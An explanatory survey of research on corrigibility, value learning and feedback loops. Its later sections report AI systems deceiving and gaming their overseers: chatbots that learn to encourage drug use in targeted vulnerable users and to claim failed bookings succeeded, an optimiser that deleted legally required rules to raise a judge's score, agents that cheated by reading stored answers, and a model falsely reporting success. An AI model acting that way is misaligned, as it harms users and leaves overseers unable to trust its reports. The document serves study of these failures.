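Most agents would prefer their successors to share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would tend to pass the distortion on to any AI it helped to build. A corrigible AI would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation. Christiano concludes that a range of starting points, which he calls a "basin of attraction", leads to the same good result.

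Suppose the travel assistant wrongly believes that its user likes central hotels. If its goal is to book central hotels, the user's complaints are an obstacle. If its goal is instead to book whatever the user likes, the complaints are useful information, and the assistant has a reason to correct its error and to help its developers build a version that understands the user better.

The argument depends on five premises:

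1. The AI's goal is what the overseer wants, and not its own current estimate of that.
2. The AI understands the overseer well enough to predict that they want to hear the truth and to be able to switch it off.
3. These predictions stay accurate in new situations.
4. The errors likely to occur in practice leave the AI's goal and these predictions intact.
5. The overseer wants the right improvements and can recognise them.

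The first premise excludes an AI that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it happens to share with its overseer. Christiano thinks even a slight difference between their goals would make such an AI an adversary. He sees the same weakness in assistance games, where a misspecified assistant can stop deferring.

Christiano defends the second premise in the most detail. Yudkowsky had suggested that only a human would find such predictions easy. Christiano replied that it is much easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a plan that does. An AI clever enough to deceive its overseer should therefore be clever enough to predict that the overseer would object.

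He mostly sets the third premise aside, suggesting that developers train the AI on deliberately difficult cases. He concedes on the fourth that some small changes to a mind would be disastrous, and claims only that the probable ones would correct themselves. The argument also depends on the fifth premise, which he doesn't state.

How fast an AI corrects its errors is different from how many it can correct. Suppose an AI has 20 errors in its beliefs about someone's values. Questions can reveal only 15 of them, and each round of questions fixes half of the errors that remain among those 15. The total falls from 20 to 12.5, then to 8.75, and approaches 5 because questions can't reveal the other 5 errors. If each round fixed 90% instead of half, the total would fall to 6.5 after one round but would still approach 5.

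Bootstrapping is supposed to do better because each improvement should also lead to better questions. Suppose each round also makes a fifth of the hidden errors detectable in the next round.

| Rounds | Errors left if questions can reach only 15 | Errors left if a fifth of the hidden ones come within reach each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
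| 10 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The two processes look almost the same for the first two rounds, so early progress is poor evidence about which one is happening. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect an AI to fix the errors that it or its overseer can notice, but the main objections concern errors that neither can notice.

### The billionaire's valet

Armstrong doubted that an AI could be corrigible without already knowing what people value. In his 2018 post *The limits of corrigibility*, he imagines an ageing billionaire who is writing a will and asks a valet to bring the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew just by putting the right photos on top.

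A good valet would choose a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows that flattery matters to him too. Should the valet coax him into admitting this? If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers it, it isn't clear which version of him the valet should obey. If he wants to give the money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, almost any explanation will shape what he ends up valuing.

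An AI could learn to avoid lies, threats and other obviously manipulative methods. Armstrong thought this would be pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. People would then have to judge its influence by the result, comparing what the billionaire ends up valuing with what he ought to value. But an AI that could make this comparison would have done nearly all the work of learning human values, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong still saw a use for weaker versions as "training wheels" while people build something better.

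Christiano replied that an overseer can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says that it wants to change the overseer's mind, the overseer can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency, unless it builds an elaborate set of lies that fit together. These tests would separate a corrigible AI from one that is working hard to deceive, and few AIs would fall in between.

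Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write the will as well as possible. Another commenter described an AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument but is completely honest, so no amount of questioning would reveal a lie. It explains these arguments so clearly that its user comes to believe something false.

This commenter also asked whether the AI should follow the user's original preferences or their current ones. If it follows the original ones, nothing pulls a misled user back towards them, but if it follows the current ones, the basin moves whenever the AI changes the user's mind. Christiano chose the current preferences. He accepted that the AI and the rest of the world would influence the user's values, and aimed for the AI to do so in ways the user wants. He considered the remaining risk a separate and less urgent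 problem, and thought that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries might have altered people's values more than AI will.

That reply defends a narrower claim than the original. The tests could catch an AI that deliberately misleads people, but questions would not uncover an honest AI's mistaken ideas about good reasoning.

### Whether people would correct their own values

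Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, applied Christiano's argument to the overseer. A person and a corrigible AI form a system that also has a distorted version of the person's true values. The person may give too much weight to a current ideology. Worse, they may have mistaken views about how to improve, such as thinking they should refuse to listen to arguments against their beliefs or choose advisers who agree with them. A perfectly corrigible AI would respect those wishes. In the made-up example, the overseer would tell the AI not to ask about the last five errors.

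The system reaches good values only if people's own values also lie in a basin of attraction, so that someone who starts with distorted values but has good help ends up with the right ones. But if such a basin exists, an AI that learns human values directly could also start with errors and recover from them. Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility would then be much weaker. Dai's argument assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny.

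One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People are less likely to be wrong about general principles of reasoning than about particular moral questions, and good principles help them notice their other mistakes. A system that carefully checks its own reasoning might therefore remove errors faster than it adds them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most about three people were working full-time on these questions in relation to AI risk.

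Another commenter thought corrigibility was still safer, because an AI that has learned values may make its best guess permanent, while a corrigible one leaves people free to change their minds. Dai replied that people with bad views about how to improve could make their mistakes permanent too. An AI that learned values directly might make the problem easier to see, since people could inspect what it had learned about their views on improvement and be alarmed.

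Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how wide the basin is, and it may have more than one lowest point. Another participant worried that people and a well-meaning AI could gradually change each other, with everyone approving each step, and end up somewhere that people today would rightly reject.

### A ship tested on a lake

Christiano's argument also describes an engineering process in which developers build an AI, look for problems and fix them, while corrigibility keeps the AI from interfering. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects this process to stop once developers have fixed every problem they can detect, with the most important problems still unfixed.

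Gillen compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag. But most of the work is calculating how the ocean differs from the lake, and if they fixed only what went wrong on the lake, the ship would sink in the storm.

For an AI, the lake stands for a laboratory where it has little power and has not thought much about its own goals. The ocean stands for the same laboratory after the AI has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and examined why it behaves as it does. Gillen lists flaws that might appear only then. Someone may have a desire so unattainable that they never think about it until it becomes achievable. An AI may consult an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does,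 and so stop consulting the overseer once it knows more about everything.

Fixing a visible problem can also conceal its cause. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a trained model is to train it against examples of that behaviour. The behaviour disappears, but nobody knows whether its cause has gone or the model has only learned to pass the test. Suppose one in five of the fixes in the made-up example merely hides the error. The visible errors still fall towards zero, so the test results look just as good, but the total number of errors approaches 8 instead of 5.

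A corrigible AI could warn its developers about its own flaws, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about the future, just as they are. One commenter asked why it couldn't report a flaw as the flaw began to matter. Gillen accepted that it could, for example if it gradually noticed that its overseer knew less than it had assumed. But he expected many changes to be sudden, since people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it all at once. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with doubts along the way, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy.

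This exchange leaves open the possibility of some correction during the dangerous period. Gillen still considers the approach nearly certain to fail. He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging how plausible each one was, and he admits that looking for flaws this way could exaggerate the risk. The ship analogy supports a weaker conclusion, that good test results are weak evidence of performance in conditions the tests don't cover.

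Peter McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility scales to value alignment*, replied that Gillen had shown that building a safe AI is hard, but not that any other goal would be safer than corrigibility. He argued that an AI that is corrigible only in familiar situations could still help its overseer find the remaining problems, and the overseer could keep it away from unfamiliar situations in the meantime. As the AI learned more about what the overseer wanted, it would need fewer instructions and end up almost indistinguishable from an AI with the right values.

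McCluskey may be right about the comparison, but one of his readers noted that the best of several poor options can still be unlikely to succeed. His argument also assumes that the AI does its best to inform people, and Gillen expects that assumption to fail.

Experiments could help settle the question. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea, with no benchmarks or training runs.

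### How close is close enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, tested mathematically whether it is enough for an AI's values to be close to people's. In their model, people give each possible state of the world a value f, and training gives the AI its own value function g. Training can guarantee that g is similar to f in some specified way. The AI then optimizes the world for g with increasing power. The researchers call g catastrophic if, as that power grows without limit, the average value of f falls to its lowest possible level, whatever the world's starting state and the AI's optimization method.

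Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning only one, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The AI agrees about three of the states but gives the crash a value of 1. One way to model its optimization is

P(state) ∝ exp(k × g(state))

where k is the AI's power and all four states are equally likely at k = 0. This is the noisy-choice formula again, with k in place of β.

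| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The first theorem covers any world with a finite number of states, values between 0 and 1, and no state that people consider perfect. If training allows the AI to be wrong about even one state, some catastrophic value function will pass training. The proof gives the worst state a value of 1 and leaves all other values unchanged. A junction with 20 switches has over a million states, so training would have to rule out an error about any of them.

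The outlook is better if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic AI has to be wrong about all of those states and also about the worst state. If 10 of 100 states are perfect and people assign at least three different levels of value to the states, an AI must be wrong about at least 11 states to be catastrophic.

The main theorem for continuous worlds gives a worse result. It assumes that the person's and the AI's values both change without sudden jumps and run from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that, at a state drawn at random from any fixed probability density, the two differ by more than a small amount α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, a catastrophic value function can always meet this guarantee, because it can have a spike at the worst state so narrow that a random state falls within it with probability less than β.

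In a third theorem, the AI cares about everything people care about. A restaurant AI, for example, might value both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction, but trade one for the other at the wrong rate. It could then serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. How bad the outcome can be depends on which combinations of the two are physically possible. The AI will at least never choose an outcome that it could improve in one respect without making it worse in another.

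These theorems prove that a catastrophic AI could pass the test, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is not a natural value function, and expect that most natural ones would be well aligned if the test were strict enough. Calculating that likelihood would require a probability for every value function that training might produce. A general preference for simple functions wouldn't supply these probabilities, because simplicity depends on the programming language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of behaviour.

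The model also defines closeness differently from Christiano, for whom an AI is close if it wants people to correct it. In the model, an AI is close if it agrees with people about nearly every state, and it receives no feedback once it is in use. At the junction, an AI that showed its plan to the operator before moving the switches would soon learn that it was wrong about the crash. So the theorems don't refute the basin of attraction, but they show that agreement in nearly every test can't replace continued correction. They also don't guarantee that correction will continue, since an AI that agrees with people about almost everything could still be wrong about the states in which it escapes their control.

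Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard the AI optimizes, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a set of options that people consider safe on the whole, ranks them by its value function, and picks at random from the top few per cent. If one in 10,000 of the original options is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%, even if its value function ranks every catastrophic option at the top.

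### Learning how to interpret feedback from feedback

Abram Demski, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used quantilizers in a design meant to make more of an AI's errors correctable. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) starts from the way children learn a language. The people around them make mistakes, their teachers sometimes correct them wrongly, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. Children learn to speak well anyway, and some come to speak better than their teachers.

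Demski wanted an AI to learn about values in the same way, treating every piece of feedback as possibly wrong. It might discover that someone's judgements are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. But a system that learns how to interpret feedback needs a standard for judging interpretations, and that standard could be wrong too.

For the travel assistant, the first level is which hotel the user wants. The second is how to interpret the user's choices, and the third is how to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. Each time developers let the system learn a level instead of fixing it in advance, they need a new standard one level up. Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level and never treating any of them as certain. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that people can comment on only a few levels,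 so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

People should also be able to comment on how the system reached its answer. Suppose an AI concludes that a person's values are whatever the person's feedback indicates. This predicts the feedback perfectly, so no further ratings will be evidence against it, but it makes manipulating the person look like a legitimate way to satisfy those values. Someone who could inspect the AI's reasoning could reject this conclusion directly. People should also be able to inspect and correct the part of the system that processes their comments, because otherwise they couldn't fix errors there.

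Demski's first design didn't let the system revise its interpretation of feedback, and a harmful component at the start could choose harmless-looking successors that carried out its aims, then disappear before anyone could object to it. The revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), works with a large collection of candidate question-answering systems:

1. People supply a starting range of candidates that they consider safe, and a simple scoring rule that takes their feedback literally.
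2. A quantilizer picks at random from the candidates that score well, which produces a new range of candidates.
3. The process draws two candidates from this range. One proposes a better scoring rule, and the other proposes a safer range to choose from.
4. The quantilizer uses both proposals to choose the next range, and the process repeats steps 3 and 4 until another round would change nothing.

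The scoring rule in the first round might count a sarcastic "great job" as praise. A later rule could account for the sarcasm, because it would come from a candidate that understands people better.

In this design, a different, separately drawn system evaluates each candidate and may detect mistakes that the candidate can't. This protects against errors that only some candidates make. But all the candidates learn from the same human data and come from the same starting range, so they may miss the same errors, as different language models often do.

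The design is also meant to keep the AI from explaining away everything people say. Literal feedback always determines the first round, so people can rule out any candidate that behaves badly, and any candidate that would tolerate such behaviour in others. Later rounds can reinterpret the same feedback. In principle, the result depends completely on what people said and reflects a careful reading of what they meant.

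### What still has to be right at the start

That guarantee holds only if all the feedback is available before the first round. In practice, people would watch the system develop and add comments along the way. The circularity would then return, because the system would interpret each new comment with whatever understanding it had by then. Demski warns that it could start ignoring feedback on important matters because it was sure that people were mistaken. He suggests restarting training from scratch whenever there is new feedback in the early stages, so that a half-trained system never interprets it.

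The starting range also has to be safe, and repetition makes this much harder. A 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 100 independent rounds comes to about 63% overall. If the risk halved every round, the total would stay below 2%. A comment under the post suggests allowing another round only when the new system has a much lower risk than the previous one. But the earlier systems would have to estimate that risk, so the first one must already be good at recognising a catastrophe.

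Demski had a deeper doubt about whether a safe starting range exists. A good question-answering system is very rare among random candidates, so the quantilizer has to be highly selective. Candidates that are just as consistent but have different values may be more common than the good ones, in which case the limit on risk is useless. Starting with a fairly good system and considering only small changes to it would help, but one changed answer could lead to a disaster several rounds later. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

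Demski's design therefore lets people correct a wider range of errors, including errors in how the AI interprets their feedback. But the AI must still start inside the basin, and nobody has shown how to tell whether a system is there.

Shah doubted that anyone needed to learn at every level. He asked whether Demski would accept a version with five levels if people could not give feedback on a sixth. Demski wanted the system to work out what people would have said about the sixth if they could keep more in mind at once. Shah also pointed out that a model can learn more than the simple rule used to train it. For example, developers could use the noisy-choice formula to train a language model that interprets instructions sensibly, even though the formula is a crude account of people.

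Demski thought the formula would eventually fail in a very capable system, because it would misread any situation where most people make the same mistake. He was also wary of plans that are "probably fine", because a system with slightly wrong values could do a lot of harm even if it were only slightly more capable than any human.

Shah didn't expect any method to work for arbitrarily capable systems. He preferred one whose failures people could notice and repair, such as an AI that acts freely only in situations on an approved list and otherwise falls back on a safe routine. People could extend the list as they learned more. This approach requires much less knowledge of human values at the start, but the AI has to recognise when a situation isn't on the list. Shah accepted that the property that keeps such an AI safe must hold even when the world changes suddenly, as it did when COVID hit.

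## Systems that influence or supply the feedback they learn from

When people correct an AI, such as by adding a situation to an approved list, their judgement helps only if it contains information that didn't come from the AI. But an AI that learns while it acts can influence the judgements it receives. For example, it can choose whom to ask, and it may be able to predict each person's answer.

### Choosing which parent to ask

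*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child would earn 10 points under the "banker" reward and only 1 under the "doctor" reward. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If the child only wants a high score under whichever reward it ends up with, it will ask the mother.

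The child learns nothing by asking, because it already knew both answers. It has picked its own reward function while seeming to take advice. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. That expectation is

expected reward function = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

where π is the agent's policy, h is a complete history of what it did and saw, and P(R | h) is the probability that the process then gives to reward function R. The process is unriggable if the result is the same for every policy, at every stage.

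An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, and the agent's experience just helps it learn those facts.

| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
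| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A chess example shows the danger of the middle case. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them anyway, because it can then meet its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

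A riggable learning process can lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under either reward function, the child still asks her, because that gets 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father would have scored a point more under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process would lead to such choices after some relabelling of its rewards.

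The agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid world, a robot could visit either parent or go straight to a pile of money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot avoided them. Until it asked, it gave the two reward functions equal weight, so it expected 4.9 points for taking the money. Under the doctor reward, taking the money scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

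An assistant that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction. The travel assistant that starts at 50% for "quiet" expects the user's first answer to move it to 73% or 27% with equal probability, which averages 50%. But this protection depends on the assistant's model of the human. An assistant that adopts whatever the user said last could steer the user toward a particular answer by choosing which hotel's photograph shows a pool.

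The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. For example, the agent could pursue the reward that people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what they would have written.

Armstrong and colleagues tried this only in the grid world, where it meant treating the mother's answer as correct. When separate coin tosses decided the parents' answers, the corrected robot averaged 5.0 points. The ordinary robot asked the father because he was nearer, and averaged 2.45.

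The remedy has serious drawbacks. Designers have to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. And if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. But Christiano and Demski wanted people to keep this power so that they could correct unforeseen errors.

### Users who reward bad advice

An uninfluenceable learning process also needs a fact about what people want that the AI can't affect, but an AI can change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation. Each may either allow undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

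Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could do when some users reward harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on ratings from users simulated by language models.

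In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs and gave high ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot at first gave almost entirely appropriate advice, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage users to give in. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

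Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot could read a short description of each user's character, and it learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

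Williams and colleagues tried two sources of outside evidence. Adding existing safety data, even at up to 75% of the training mix, hardly reduced the harmful advice but made the model look better on the benchmarks. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the second AI was less likely to notice.

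Larger models are not reliably safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of these settings, where half the users were vulnerable to exploitation. They measured harm with a separate AI judge, so that a model couldn't appear safe just by learning what the training judge rewarded, and checked its ratings against those of three people. The table shows the correlation between a model's size and how much more it exploited vulnerable users than other users.

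| Setting | How the model could identify vulnerable users | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | A description of their character | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky actions | Their writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Their writing style | +0.72 |

Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as whether the model was playing a therapist and whether it had to infer who was vulnerable. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful.

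Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that hiding all information about users from the model spreads the problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

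The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but it had become more willing to take a poster's side. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference, as the rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request.

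This fits Williams's result. A model that can't tell who wants validation does best by being a little more agreeable with everyone. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users.

This change was visible when compared with the forum's verdicts, but standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly didn't detect it. The researchers used the verdicts for testing, not training. They did try replacing the users' reactions with ratings from another AI that didn't know what each user wanted. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, this reduced the effect of having half the users seek validation only from 17 points to 13, probably because the rater could still see users' reactions in the conversation.

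These users were all simulated, but research with people suggests that agreeable answers can also change the person who gives the next rating. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more than people did. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the sycophantic models more. Ratings collected weeks later, after users had seen the results of the advice, would be better evidence, but none of the three training studies used them.

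### Raters whose standards move

People's standards can also shift without anyone trying to influence them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers weren't told this. Between rounds, the team adjusted its AI system to match the first ratings, then used it to select the second set of ideas.

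| | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| AI-generated ideas | +0.29 |
| The unchanged idea | +0.44 |
| AI-generated ideas, after subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea | −0.16 |

Without the unchanged idea for comparison, the team might have concluded that learning from the first ratings had improved the system. But the evidence of drift is weak, because the rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The corrected result is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.45. The apparent gain is therefore not good evidence that the ideas improved, though they may have. The study also doesn't show that the AI caused the drift. Reading AI-generated ideas may have lowered the researchers' standards, or they may have become used to the questionnaire.

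Repeating an unchanged item takes little effort, and the researchers recommend this check for any system that learns from ratings over time. One item per person is too few to conclude much about an individual, because two ratings by the same person had to differ by about 4.4 points before the difference was clearly more than noise. The check would also miss a change that affected only ratings of the AI's work. If raters had come to like the AI's style, their rating of an idea written by a person might not have changed.

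### A model that rewards its own favourite answer

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains on its own scores. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical guarantee for a simplified version, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives the answer:

r(answer) = log π(answer)

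Under the earlier formula for training with a penalty, the ideal new model is proportional to π × exp(r) when the penalty's strength is one. With r = log π, exp(r) = π, so each round squares the old probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

Suppose a user describes a bad plan. The model has a 60% chance of praising it and a 40% chance of pointing out the flaw.

| Round | Chance of praise | Chance of pointing out the flaw |
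|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If the model had started with a 60% chance of pointing out the flaw, it would have become just as certain to do so. The scores contain no information about which answer is better.

The guarantee concerns how often a trained model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability, at most about

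1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the favourite and the runner-up, measured in log-probability. The proof assumes that both stay above zero throughout, and that training can produce the ideal updated model. κ₀ measures how unsure the model was at the start, as the average of one divided by its favourite's probability.

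The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model. But κ₀ measures only how unsure that model was, not whether it preferred good answers. In the ideal update, the model's top-ranked answer never changes, so the starting model completely determines the final answer. The extra rounds can also at most halve the bound, because by these definitions κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first.

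Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The bound doesn't refer to such a preference in later rounds either. The model converges on its own opinion, so the result matches human values only as far as that opinion did at the start.

Self-rewarding can still help when the model's most common answer is usually right, because training makes the model give that answer more consistently. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared training on correct answers with training on a model's own majority vote. The two methods did equally well at first. With further training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, under every combination of settings tested.

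Accuracy can fall below its starting level because training on one question also changes the answers to others. In the runs that collapsed in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the network eventually gave the same answer to every input. Its answers agreed perfectly with each other but were right no more often than chance, although one network that was confident from the start stayed well above chance. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse if the training algorithm adds it at the right point. The bonus keeps the network producing a variety of answers but doesn't identify which is right.

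Developers have used checks on correctness where they can. While training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how software environments will respond, its developers found that the model raised its score by praising itself. They made part of the reward depend on fixed rules for correctness, which self-praise can't affect. Even a single outside check can lead a model to revise its answers more. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models revise their own answers ten times. The revisions shrank by 55%, with no improvement in accuracy on arithmetic and code. When the models received one outside check at the third step, the next revisions were 28% larger than those before it, though this figure measures how much the text changed, not whether it became more accurate. Fixed rules also can't determine whether a user would be better off hearing praise or criticism.

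### An optimiser that deleted the right rules

Using one AI to judge another separates doing the work from judging it, but the judge can still mislead the system that learns from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that check contracts and rate computer code. One AI did the work by following written instructions, a second judged the results, and a third rewrote the instructions to raise the score.

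The reference labels for the compliance checks came from human reviewers, but a bug in the software that loaded them changed some violations to "no violation", even where the reviewer's written comment described a violation. One affected contract lacked legally required tax clauses. The first AI correctly pointed this out, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked its answer wrong. The third AI then removed the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the system worse at checking compliance.

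Here the judge was only applying a bad label, but the optimiser also found weaknesses in the judge itself. The judge favoured explanations that used certain terms, so the optimiser made every explanation start with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defects.

In the code-rating system, four rewrites of the judge's instructions failed to raise its exact agreement with reference scores above the original 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement only to 51.9%. This agreement is partly between one AI and another, because a model adjusted to match human experts produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code samples.

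Wahi's main remedy was to let mechanical checks overrule the AI judge. The system also tested each change on cases that the optimiser had never seen, and on some cases that a system could pass only by cheating. The idea for the second kind came by accident, from a test that required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 tests, including that one, which showed that they were cheating. They had found the stored answers, and without access to files they passed only 68.1% of the tests.

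In about 50 rounds of changes, these checks blocked or reversed 13. An AI reviewer had approved six of those, but they made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In the largest test set, a round of optimisation improved results by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on 19 unseen cases, which suggests the gain was real.

But testing on unseen cases can't reveal an error that is also in those cases' labels. If the same bug had altered those labels, deleting the tax rules would have raised the score there too. The data already included the reviewers' comments, which contradicted the labels. A person who read the two together would have seen that something was wrong and could have stopped the loop.

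### Reviewers who share the author's mistakes

Some researchers hope to use AI to make later AI systems safe. Each system would help produce evidence that the next one is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. This is another form of bootstrapping, in which the AI systems supply research instead of answers to questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

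Much of this research depends on judgement, such as deciding whether an AI that behaves well in a test will also behave well in use. Training an AI to do this research using human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI reviewers that share weights, training data or a reward model with that AI don't solve this, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

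Shared mistakes also make a large body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all conclude the next AI is safe and all rely on the same assumption. For illustration, suppose the AI is equally likely to be scheming or not. Each paper is certain to conclude that a safe AI is safe, and has a one in three chance of concluding the same about a scheming AI. If the papers' errors are independent and all ten conclude that the AI is safe, the chance that it is scheming is 1 in 59,050. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would conclude that even a scheming AI is safe. The chance that the AI is scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another 90 papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

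Human scientists share mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on such correction, because people might release a dangerous AI before discovering that the evidence was wrong.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and it doesn't estimate how common undetected errors are. People caught the errors it cites from current models. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time on impossible programming tasks, which testers could tell because they knew the tasks were impossible.

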